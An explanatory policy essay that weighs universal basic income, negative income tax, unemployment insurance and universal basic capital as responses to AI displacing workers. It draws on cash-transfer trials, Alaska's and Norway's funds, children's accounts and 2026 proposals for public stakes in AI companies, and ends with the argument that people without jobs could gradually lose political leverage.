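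They also assume that general revenue pays for the UBI, and they caution that their results "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs." If a tax on each automated job paid for it instead, the tax would lead firms to automate less. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a different model, in which the tax determines how much firms automate and the rebate determines only who gets the money. In one example with a 20% tax, low-skilled households with little wealth receive 0.048 units each from an equal rebate and 0.112 from a targeted one. This is a reason to target the rebate, but targeting does not change how many jobs survive in this model.

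### What recent cash trials found

The largest American trial of regular cash payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023 in parts of Illinois and Texas, according to UChicago Urban Labs. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman backed, organised it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,000 randomly chosen people received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, with household incomes of at most three times the poverty line. Their household income had averaged about $29,900 a year, and the payments raised it by about 40%.

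| Outcome | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|
| Participant's own income, without the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Labour force participation | 3.9 percentage points lower |
| Hours worked | 1 to 2 fewer a week |
| Average spell without work | 0.8 months longer (7.8 months in the control group) |
| Quality of jobs | No improvement |
| Wellbeing | Higher in the first year, then no difference |

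Participants' partners cut their hours by about as much as the participants did. For each dollar of payments, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. This moderate effect doesn't support the fear that people would give up work altogether.

It also gives little evidence that people would use the time to find better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Most of the extra time went on leisure. People in their twenties may be an exception. CBPP, a Washington think tank that favours more generous income support, reports in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* that they worked a little under two hours less a week and spent most of that time on education. It found no effect on employment among people aged 30 to 40. The estimates for separate age groups are imprecise, however, and the trial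 found no significant rise overall in the number of people completing degrees.

Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services and saved little. OpenResearch's report, quoted in Futurism, found that recipients had less stress and less trouble affording food in the first year, but not in the second or third. OpenResearch added that cash alone couldn't solve problems such as chronic illness or expensive housing.

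Smaller payments had less effect on work. Chelsea, Massachusetts, gave 1,067 people $400 a month for nine months, and Baby's First Years gave 400 low-income new mothers $333 a month for six years. Neither evaluation found a significant effect on employment. These results are consistent with the OpenResearch trial, whose monthly payments were more than twice as large.

Many other pilots have taken place in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to an article on the Economic Security Project's *In the Media* page, pilots there used more than $65 million of public money from 2019 to 2025 and had at least 10,000 recipients. The organisers chose recipients by characteristics such as income, housing or family situation, so none of these schemes was universal.

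The 2026 Bay Area reports are more useful for showing how payments fit into people's lives than for measuring effects. In May, UWBA's *Guaranteed Basic Income Convening* (2026) included a presentation on Mountain View, where 166 households with an average income of about $19,000 had received $500 a month for two years. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), the reporter Eli Tan describes people who received about $1,300 a month for a year from pilots that Google helped to fund. One young mother, who was attending community college, was able to take in her mother and sister after a death in the family. Further inland, in Yolo County, UC Davis researchers followed 76 mostly single-parent families. The payments kept them above the poverty line for two years but didn't make them financially independent.

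The AI Dividend is the pilot most closely related to AI, and one of the smallest. Two nonprofits started it in March 2026 to pay $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. Its initial $300,000 is enough for 25 workers. BIEN (2026), an international network that promotes basic income, notes that the scheme doesn't meet its definition of basic income, which requires payments to everyone.

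These trials are weak evidence about mass displacement. During the OpenResearch trial, American unemployment fell from nearly 7% to under 4%, and incomes rose in both groups. People who worked less did so when jobs were fairly easy to find, and no trial has tested whether people could live on the payment when they couldn't find work. The payments also raised participants' incomes by 40%, whereas the clerk would have only her $12,000, 80% less than her previous income. Like most of the 1970s experiments, the trial had too few participants in any one place to affect rents, wages or taxes.

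### Income without work or influence

A payment can't give people the purpose, company and standing that many get from a job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) observes that economists who forecast how many jobs AI will affect rarely consider how losing those jobs would affect wellbeing. The OpenResearch results don't settle how people would fare without work, because the payments supplemented work for most recipients rather than replacing it.

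Sperling would use the gains from AI to create what he calls "double dignity jobs", which give workers decent pay and help other people live with dignity. The United States has about 1.5 million skilled support workers for people with disabilities, he writes, but 8 to 16 million Americans have conditions such as autism, Down syndrome or cerebral palsy. About 8 million pupils attend schools without a counsellor. He points out that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal deliberately favoured jobs over unconditional payments, even where payments were more efficient.

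The needs he describes are real, and they would exist even if AI displaced nobody. But 20 million jobs would be about one for every eight Americans now in work, and not every displaced accountant would make a good carer. Turnover among support workers is already about 40% a year, largely because of low pay. The plan also depends on people still wanting humans to do this work when machines can do much of it. A UBI doesn't prevent any of these jobs and might help people accept modest wages in them, but it would compete with the plan for the same tax revenue.

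The objection about influence is more serious in a decoupling, and it applies to a UBI as much as to a negative income tax. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, told the Asterisk panel that recipients would have to hope the payments didn't shrink, since the government would no longer depend on taxing their work. The journalist Kelsey Piper said this reminded her of the American government's sudden cuts to foreign aid that people relied on to survive.

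Supporters of UBI share some of this concern. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, warns that technology companies could use a guaranteed payment to win acceptance for disruption while a few people keep ownership and the gains. A UBI may still be a little safer from cuts than a negative income tax, because cutting it would hurt every voter. Sperling thinks extending targeted benefits to the middle class would provide much of the same political protection for less money.

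### The case for paying everyone

Because a UBI pays everyone, it reaches the new graduates, freelancers and workers on reduced pay whom unemployment insurance can miss.

Universal basic income also doesn't require anyone to prove that AI caused their job loss. When Epic Games laid off over 1,000 people, it stressed that it wasn't replacing them with AI, according to Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers*. Former workers would have trouble disproving such a claim even if it were false. A scheme that covered all displaced workers, whatever the cause, would still need rules for who counts as displaced.

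Universal payments can also be fast if the government already knows where to send them. In spring 2020 the US Treasury began depositing payments of $1,200 about two weeks after Congress approved them, while many unemployed people waited months for their benefits. People who hadn't filed tax returns often waited longer for the $1,200. Simple payments can still go wrong. Chapin Hall (2026), an evaluation of a pilot in Alameda, California, quotes a participant who couldn't see her balance for two or three months because the app didn't work, and who found that many shops wouldn't accept her payment card.

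Critics and defenders of UBI both appeal to dignity. Sperling associates it with useful, well-paid work. Mureithi thinks people should be able to live decently without depending entirely on having a job. A UBI also spares recipients having to prove that they are poor or looking for work.

A related argument for a UBI is that it would support people who do unpaid work. A parent who looks after a disabled child full time has no wage to insure, and most benefit systems give no credit for the work. ESPLERP (2026), a sex workers' rights group that evaluated a guaranteed care income in San Francisco, wants Congress to count unpaid family care as work. A UBI would support carers without redefining work. It probably wouldn't lead to much more care, though. OpenResearch's participants had more free time, but Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time they spent on childcare.

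Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks ordinary welfare programmes can support people who lose work to new technology. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, since many are children, retired or caring for someone, and rich countries already know how to support people without work. This is a good answer to the claim that only a UBI could cope with high unemployment. But separate programmes need eligibility rules, and some people, such as the graduate with no work history, can fail to qualify for any of them.

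### When most workers have lost income

The case for targeting depends on most people not needing help. The table assumes that about 160 million people have jobs before AI displaces any of them, and that each earns $60,000. Its last column covers only the UBI paid to these 160 million people, because retired people and others outside the workforce receive UBI regardless of how many jobs disappear.

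| Workers displaced | Share of workforce | Cost of replacing 60% of their wages | Share of workers' UBI going to people who keep their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6% | $360 billion | 94% |
| 40 million | 25% | $1.4 trillion | 75% |
| 90 million | 56% | $3.2 trillion | 44% |
| 130 million | 81% | $4.7 trillion | 19% |

If 10 million workers lose their jobs, it is hard to justify paying everyone because of job loss alone. At 90 million, replacing 60% of displaced workers' wages costs as much as the UBI, though it pays each of them three times as much. At 130 million, a test to exclude people who don't need the money would exclude fewer than one worker in five, and taxes could recover the payment from most of those workers.

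Past wages also become a poor guide to what anyone should receive. Fifteen years into a decoupling, a former lawyer might still be receiving 60% of the large salary she earned in a job that no longer exists, while her thirty-year-old neighbour, who never had the chance to earn such a salary, gets nothing. A flat payment would be cruder but easier to defend.

The objection that $12,000 is too little doesn't weaken in the same way, because more people would have nothing else to live on. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls UBI expensive but says some form of it may become necessary if AI automates all or nearly all work. It suggests tying the payment to total output, disposable income or capital. If output per person doubled and the UBI doubled with it, the clerk would receive $24,000 a year, or 40% of her old salary.

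## Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives each person income-producing assets, usually shares, so that they receive dividends from companies instead of a benefit from the state. With a universal basic income (UBI), even one that rises with output, people would still depend on the government to keep paying it.

UBC differs from a sovereign wealth fund, though people often confuse the two. In a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the capital and decides whether to pay out the returns or spend them on public services. According to Fortune (2026), 67 countries have such funds. UBC also differs from a UBI, which pays cash and leaves the ownership of capital as it is.

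Sam Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a portion of a powerful AI system's capacity to use, sell or give away. Berggruen and Gardels note in *Universal Basic Capital*, a proposal from the Berggruen Institute think tank, that nobody has shown how to divide it up in practice. A fixed amount of computing would lose value as computing got cheaper. A fixed share of all computing would hold its value better, but most people would probably sell theirs, so distributing computing would be an awkward way to pay a dividend.

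### Who controls the capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, the economists Trammell and Ho (2026) order these proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Arrangement | Who owns the capital | What citizens control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Nothing |
| UBI | Private owners | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
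| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Their votes for politicians who are also shareholders |
| UBC | Each citizen | Their own dividends and shareholder votes |
| UBC with "kill switches" | Each citizen | All of that, plus the power to shut down particular machines |

The last row, a kill switch, is an extreme case that Trammell and Ho include to show how far control could go. Workers can stop production by going on strike, and a kill switch would let people without jobs do something similar by stopping the machines. Trammell and Ho warn that it could be very dangerous for critical infrastructure.

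The order isn't strict, because a democratically run state fund that votes a large block of shares might give people more influence than they would have as 270 million separate shareholders. But both the fund and individual shareholders keep receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, whereas a government that relies on taxing the company may lose the revenue.

Handing out assets still needs a justification, because the state could hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho compare this to the choice between food stamps and cash, and give three reasons for choosing assets. People may save too little or invest badly, because they are used to living on wages. Concentrated ownership may give the very rich too much political power, which harms everyone else. And the state may be able to manage investments more cheaply than individuals can, especially if only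 large investors can buy into private companies.

The case for cash is that people know their own needs. A mother who is behind on her rent gains more from $5,000 now than from $5,000 of shares she can't sell, and anyone who distrusts the government's promises can spend a UBI on shares or a small farm. This argument answers the first reason fairly well, and low-cost index funds partly answer the third. But it doesn't answer the second, because each person who sells their shares makes ownership only slightly more concentrated, so people have little incentive to keep them for everyone else's sake.

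### A hedge against falling wages

The main economic argument for UBC is that capital should pay more in the scenario where work pays less. In the earlier example of decoupling, output doubled while the labour share fell from 60% to 25%, so total wages fell by a sixth and total capital income rose to 3.75 times its old level.

Suppose a worker's pay falls in line with total pay, from $60,000 to $50,000. She also owns $90,000 of shares that pay 4%, or $3,600 a year. If her dividends grow as fast as all capital income, they reach $13,500, and the extra $9,900 almost replaces her lost pay. Her dividends adjust without a new law, as payments under a negative income tax do, and she still has the shares if the decoupling never happens.

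However, part of the growth in capital income goes to whoever paid for the new machines. If the economy ends up with three times as much capital, the income on each dollar of capital rises by only a quarter. Her dividends then reach $4,500, and the extra $900 replaces less than a tenth of what she lost. The effectiveness of the hedge therefore depends on what is scarce. If firms can build another data centre whenever it would be profitable, competition will push the return on each one back towards normal. Owners of things that rivals can't easily copy, such as a dominant AI model or land with a large power supply, could do much better.

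The fund also has to buy its shares early. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so a fund that buys after an AI boom pays for much of the gain. It then protects people only if more income shifts from labor to capital than investors expected.

In an ordinary recession, the hedge loses value just as people lose their jobs. American share prices fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009, while unemployment climbed towards 10%. Someone who lost a job in early 2009 and had to sell shares to pay the mortgage sold them when prices were near their lowest.

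### A broad fund or AI shares

Which shares people own also matters. The invented figures below show what $100 becomes in a broad fund with 30% of its money in listed AI firms, and in a fund that holds only those firms.

| What happens | Broad fund | AI shares only |
|---|---|---|
| Listed AI firms quadruple in value and other firms lose 20% | $176 | $400 |
| AI firms compete their profits away and other firms gain 60% from using AI | $142 | $100 |
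| Private or foreign AI firms win; listed AI firms lose 50% and others 20% | $71 | $50 |
| AI disappoints; AI firms lose 70% and others gain 10% | $86 | $30 |

AI shares are a stronger hedge than the broad fund if AI firms keep the profits. But railways and airlines changed the economy without making most of their shareholders rich, and the same could happen with AI. The broad fund gains in the first two cases, so it is the safer choice for people who couldn't absorb the loss from a wrong guess. The large loss on AI shares in the last row matters less than it seems, because wages would probably hold up if AI disappointed.

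Both funds fail in the third case, when workers most need them. American index funds hold few private companies directly. In June 2026 OpenAI was still private and worth about $850 billion, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic filed to list its shares in October at a reported value of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, by the entrepreneur Diamandis (2026). Index investors get a share of such companies only after most of their growth in value.

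For most countries, the larger worry is that the companies that profit from AI will be foreign. In a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025) warn that workers may lose their jobs in one country while the profits go to firms based in another. A Slovak government can't easily tax an American AI company, but a Slovak fund can buy its shares. Ownership therefore gives small countries a claim on profits they may not be able to tax, provided they can afford the shares. In *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, Equal Right calls for a global fund, since a purely national one would leave out people in countries without AI companies.

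### How much capital it would take

Suppose the government invests $5,000 for a newborn and the money grows by 5% a year after inflation. At 18 the child has

$5,000 × 1.05¹⁸ ≈ $12,000

A fund can usually pay out about 4% a year without shrinking, so the account yields $480 a year, or $40 a month. The programme would be cheap, at about $18 billion a year for the 3.6 million children born annually in the United States. But to draw $12,000 a year, as much as the UBI in the last section, the owner would need to leave the account untouched until age 84.

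An annual income of $12,000 requires $300,000 of capital at a 4% return. For 270 million adults, that is $81 trillion. The Federal Reserve put the net worth of American households, including their homes and pensions, at roughly $180 trillion in late 2025, so the fund would need about 45% of it. The fund would also be larger than the total value of all shares listed on American exchanges, which was between $60 trillion and $70 trillion at the time.

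The fund could be smaller if it only had to pay $12,000 a year after a decoupling. If payouts then rose to 3.75 times their earlier level, as in the favourable version of the hedge, $80,000 per adult would be enough to pay $3,200 a year before the decoupling and $12,000 a year after it. The fund would still need $21.6 trillion, and if payouts rose by only a quarter, each adult would receive $4,000 a year.

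AI profits might eventually become large enough to close the gap. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimates that these profits could finance a universal income worth 11% of output, about the size of the $12,000 payment, once AI is five to six times as productive as existing automation. The estimate uses a simplified model in which AI creates no new jobs, and economists have no agreed way to tell how close AI is to that threshold.

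### Who would hand over the assets

Berggruen and Gardels call UBC "pre-distribution" because it builds people's wealth beforehand instead of redistributing other people's income afterwards. They argue that UBI leaves the underlying inequality alone, since the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares and would go on owning them. They are right about ownership, but UBC doesn't make a given income cheaper to provide. Generating the $3.2 trillion a year that the UBI would cost takes $81 trillion of capital at a 4% return, and someone has to supply that capital first. UBC changes who controls the income and brings the cost forward.

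Compulsory saving is one way to build individually owned capital. Australia began requiring contributions for nearly all employees in 1992, and Berggruen and Gardels put the total saved at about 4.2 trillion Australian dollars, more than the country's annual output. But the contributions are a percentage of wages, so someone who has never had a job has no account, and a decoupling would cut off much of the money going in.

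The Berggruen Institute also worked on a "data dividend" for California. Large companies would pay 1% of what they earn in the state from targeted advertising, sales of personal data and platforms such as eBay. On 2021 figures, this would have raised $434 million a year, or about $14 for each adult Californian. The tax base would be larger now, particularly if it included AI models trained on people's data, but companies could leave if no other state had such a tax. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Governor Newsom had since ordered a study of giving every resident a stake in stocks, bonds or wealth funds.

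Another suggestion, from advisers to the new federal children's accounts, is to lend each child $1,000 and collect it at 18 without interest. At 5% real growth, the account would hold about $2,400 in today's money. With 2% inflation, the repayment would be worth about $700, leaving the child about $1,700. The government would pay the interest on its borrowing and would have to decide what to do if a child's account had lost money.

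Most of the attention in 2026 has gone to a different source, shares in the AI companies themselves. OpenAI published its policy ideas on April 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The best known is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. In Trammell and Ho's terms, this is a sovereign wealth fund, because citizens would own no shares of their own. OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on capital and automated labour, and incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers, as City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’ as it sounds alarm* describes. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

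OpenAI's paper left open where the fund's money would come from. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that Altman has elsewhere proposed that companies above a certain size hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If the companies issued new shares to pay this and the fund never sold any, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and 40% after twenty.

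News reports in July 2026 described a much smaller offer. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks about public ownership, and Moon (2026) reports that Altman had suggested that all the leading AI companies contribute a 5% stake.

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that a company that later issued new shares, even to pay its staff, would have to give up half of those too. Companies would separate their AI business from the rest, and the government would own part of only the AI business. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and promises every American more than $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. Many fast-growing companies pay no dividend, so the fund might have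 to sell shares to make these payments.

In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and the company mentions workers hurt by AI as one possible use. But Anthropic owns the fund, and nobody outside the company has a right to its money, so it belongs in the philanthropy row of Trammell and Ho's ordering.

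The next table shows what each American adult's share would be worth if each stake were divided equally among all of them. It uses the June valuation for OpenAI and the lower of the two reported values for Anthropic.

| Source of assets | Total value | Per adult | Yearly income at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $157 | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $75 billion | $278 | $11 |
| Sanders' fund | $7 trillion | $25,900 | $1,040 |
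| Enough for $12,000 a year | $81 trillion | $300,000 | $12,000 |

Voluntary gifts of 5% are far too small to replace anyone's wages, although they could grow. Even taking half of the AI companies would fund only about a twelfth of the UBI.

Critics also question the companies' motives. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats OpenAI's paper as advertising. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owned 5% of every AI company would have a financial reason to treat them leniently. A broad index fund reduces this conflict of interest because it also holds shares in the companies that AI firms might harm.

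### Selling, borrowing and voting

If owners can sell their shares freely, many will. In 1992, Russia gave almost 150 million citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Prices were rising fast and few people knew what the vouchers were worth, so many sold them cheaply to dealers, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. Americans with brokerage apps are better informed, but anyone without a wage has a strong reason to sell.

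A ban on selling shares keeps ownership widespread, but someone facing eviction may have thousands of dollars they can't use. The ban would also have to cover borrowing against the shares, because lenders would end up with the shares of people who defaulted. Trammell and Ho note that American law already stops people from borrowing against their Social Security, and a similar ban could apply here. One compromise is to let people spend the dividends but never sell the shares, which would return to the fund when the owner died. In practice, this is very close to a UBI whose amount depends on company profits.

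Shareholder votes are supposed to set UBC apart, but when people own shares through an index fund, the fund's manager generally votes for them. A UBC scheme built on ordinary index funds would therefore give a few asset managers control over a very large part of the economy. Managers could pass the votes on to account holders, but small shareholders in the United States seldom vote even the shares they hold directly.

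Sanders would give the votes to seven commissioners whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. According to the bill's summary, quoted in Newsday, they would use the votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", which half the shares would allow them to do. Seven people can coordinate much better than 270 million. But a president with a friendly Senate could fill the commission with allies, and ordinary people would have no more say over it than over other federal agencies.

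### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982 from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue. According to Diamandis, the fund began with a deposit of $734,000 and was worth $91.9 billion in June 2026, or about $124,000 for each of roughly 740,000 residents. Paying out 4% of that would give each resident almost $5,000. The actual dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, because the state now spends most of what it withdraws from the fund on public services.

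Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Because everyone in the state gets the money, their result reflects both people who may work less and people who find jobs in the shops and restaurants where recipients spend their dividends. Most cash trials miss the second group. The result applies to payments of one or two thousand dollars a year, and nobody knows whether it would hold at $12,000. Alaska also doesn't fund the dividend with an income tax, which might have discouraged work.

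Alaska's experience is less encouraging about how secure the payments are. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Residents own no part of the fund, so they had no claim to the vetoed money. If each had held $124,000 of shares in their own name, the governor would have had to tax them or take the shares to get the same money.

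Norway's fund is much larger. Berggruen and Gardels put it at $1.8 trillion in 2025, or about $320,000 for each of 5.6 million Norwegians. It is the only big national fund near $300,000 per person, and Norway, a small country, saved oil revenue for three decades to reach that level. The fund invests only abroad, so Norwegians share in the profits of foreign AI companies, but it pays no individual dividends. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year through the ordinary budget, so Trammell and Ho class it as closer to universal basic services, the free public provision of what people need.

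Neither place had to take the money from existing shareholders, because the public already owned most of the oil. In Britain, the MP Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*, but a country that doesn't own its AI companies would have to tax, borrow or negotiate to fill one.

### Accounts for children

Britain has tried something closer to UBC. The Child Trust Fund covered children born between September 2002 and January 2011. At first it gave each newborn at least £250, with more for poorer families. Children could not withdraw the money until they turned 18. A new government cut the payments in 2010 and then ended the scheme to save money. Berggruen and Gardels consider it a clear success because it opened 6.3 million accounts and these held £9 billion by April 2023, only £2 billion of it contributed by the government.

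That comes to about £1,400 per account, which is a useful sum at 18 but not an income. The rest of the growth came from investment returns and from families, and families with spare money can add the most. People also can't control assets they don't know they have. In 2024 the British tax authority said that more than 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 hadn't claimed their accounts, which were worth about £2,200 on average.

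The United States created its own version, Trump Accounts, in the tax law of July 2025. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18. Relatives and others can add up to $5,000 a year. Diamandis reports that the government automatically enrolled more than 60 million children in October 2026. Most of them were born too early for the $1,000, but Michael Dell, the computer manufacturer, has given $6.25 billion to put $250 into the accounts of 25 million children. Elon Musk has promised every American child one share of SpaceX, then worth $146.

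With 5% real growth, the $1,000 becomes about $2,400 at 18. A child whose family adds $5,000 every year ends up with about $143,000, nearly 60 times as much. A policy meant to spread ownership could therefore widen the wealth gap between young adults, unless the government makes larger deposits for poorer children. Still, the federal government could already mail cheques, and the accounts now give it a way to distribute shares to tens of millions of people if Congress ever wants to give them more.

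### Adults who lose their jobs first

A child who gets an account in 2026 can't use it until 2044. The payroll clerk from the earlier examples, if she is 45 now, gets nothing from this policy. Giving every adult $5,000 of shares today would cost $1.35 trillion and pay each person $200 a year.

The same assets are more useful as savings to draw on. If the clerk had $12,000 in an account she could spend from, it would replace half her old wage for about 21 weeks, almost as long as unemployment benefits last in most states. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues propose personal savings accounts that can carry people through a moderate rise in unemployment in which most displaced workers eventually find new work. Where people already have large locked savings, governments could release part of them, perhaps a third, after declaring a long period of high unemployment.

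That condition protects retirement savings but makes the help depend on an official decision. A worker displaced before the declaration would have to wait, even if her occupation had already disappeared. Releasing savings early can also be expensive. In 2020, Australia let people affected by the pandemic withdraw up to 20,000 Australian dollars from their retirement accounts. They took out nearly 40 billion, much of it soon after share prices had fallen sharply.

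The people who most need savings are the least able to build them. Across the rich countries that Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues compare, the poorest 40% of households hold 3% of all wealth on average, and in most of the countries with data the lowest-earning fifth spend more than their income. Forcing them to save would leave them with less to live on, as evidence from Israel's pension reform suggests. The paper therefore favours subsidies for low earners and gives particular attention to the self-employed, who have little or no unemployment insurance in countries such as Switzerland.

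A state fund can reach displaced adults sooner than individual accounts can, because it can pay everyone, whatever their age, as soon as it has assets. With Sanders' $7 trillion, the clerk would get about $1,000 in the first year, which is less than she would get from two weeks of unemployment insurance in a state that replaces half her wage.

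## Agency and feasibility, and why they pull apart

Policies that give people more control over their lives are often harder to fund, run or pass. Unemployment insurance (UI) can pay a laid-off worker within weeks, but she has to keep looking for a job and the payments soon stop. Universal basic capital (UBC) could one day give her an income from assets she owns, with no conditions and no end date, but building a large enough fund would take decades.

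Agency includes choice over one's own time and spending, bargaining power with employers and other firms, and security against later government cuts to the payment. People can have one without the others. For example, a pensioner can spend her time and money as she likes but has no way to put pressure on a company, while a unionised dockworker can help shut down a port but may have little say over his shifts.

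A policy is feasible only if it has funding, political support and administrative capacity. The 2020 expansion of unemployment insurance had the first two, but state computer systems couldn't handle it.

### Leaving work by choice or by force

Many people already live without a job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a September 2026 review by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares the unemployed with retirees, lottery winners, spouses who depend on a partner's income and citizens of the Gulf states. It finds that people who choose to stop working mostly do well, while people whose work ends against their will mostly don't.

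Losing a job lowers life satisfaction and harms mental health by more than the lost income can explain. After plant closures in Denmark, mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the year of the job loss and still 11% higher 20 years later. Denmark has generous unemployment benefits, so benefits don't prevent all the harm. They seem to reduce it, though, since unemployment has a smaller effect on suicide risk in American states that pay higher benefits.

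Retirees have no job either, but more than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In a study that followed people through retirement, about 70% reported little change in wellbeing, and about 25% felt worse at first and then recovered. But among the 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they had no choice about retiring, wellbeing declines much as it does among the unemployed.

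These comparisons may overstate the effect of choice. Illness and layoffs often force people to retire, and both make people unhappy whether or not they retire. Researchers adjust for health and income, but the adjustments are rarely complete. Social standing also affects how people feel about being out of work. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age, their life satisfaction rose although their income and daily routine hardly changed, presumably because nobody expected them to have a job any more. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or many people in the same region are also out of work, so some of the stigma might fade in a decoupling.

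Most people who could afford to stop working keep working. In American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of lottery winners did so, including in a study where the average prize was $7.2 million in today's money. Many of the Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours instead of quitting.

How much a universal basic income (UBI) expands choice therefore depends on whether the recipient has a job. Someone with a job can use it to quit or work less. For someone who has just been laid off, it replaces part of the lost income but doesn't make the job loss voluntary. Lost income is still a large part of the harm. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain predicted wellbeing better than the loss of status, routine or shared purpose did. A negative income tax (NIT) works much like a UBI for people on low incomes. Unemployment insurance (UI) expands choice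 less because it generally excludes people who quit.

The argument for owning capital draws more on evidence about dependence. Financially independent women find it easier to leave unhappy marriages. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%. Marriage is only a loose analogy for a citizen's relationship with the state, but in both cases people who rely on someone else's money have few options if the arrangement turns bad. Shares in their own names would protect them better than a benefit, though shares they can't sell would give them little choice in the meantime.

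Job programmes can give people back the option of working. Young men who took part in the Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal work scheme, lived about a year longer as a result and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. In Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private ones, but governments have offered them high pay and light workloads. Many young people there stay unemployed while they wait for such a job. Full-time posts may not be necessary. Older people who volunteer for an hour or two a week seem to benefit, although this is partly because healthier people are more likely to volunteer.

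Offering people a job gives them another choice, but requiring them to take it to receive money removes the choice to receive the money without working. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) cites a result that such a condition makes sense only if work benefits other people or if workers underestimate how much they benefit from it. Most of the lottery winners kept working without such a condition.

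### Would people without jobs lose their leverage?

Security is harder to judge, because it depends on how governments would behave in an economy nobody has seen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over their governments little by little, without any AI system trying to seize power. Applied to payments for people without work, the argument runs as follows:

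1. Governments and markets broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers.
3. As AI takes over the work, firms and states need people less, and strikes lose their force.
4. The owners of AI can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so votes count for less too.
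5. A government that lives on AI profits then has little to lose by cutting payments to people without jobs.

Strikes would clearly lose their force, since a strike by people whom machines can replace does little harm to an employer. The link between taxes and political influence needs evidence. Irwin cites rentier states, which live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work, and claims that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for subsidies and comfortable public jobs. The Gulf states are better evidence that a government can support people generously without giving them much say. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* reports that when oil revenue fell in the 2010s and Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities, people protested, and the authorities often responded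 with more repression.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns of political dangers if workers own little capital, but gives Norway and its oil fund as a counterexample. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that people keep their influence more easily if strong institutions exist before the money arrives. But the Norwegian state still needs its people's work, which it taxes heavily, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs that work.

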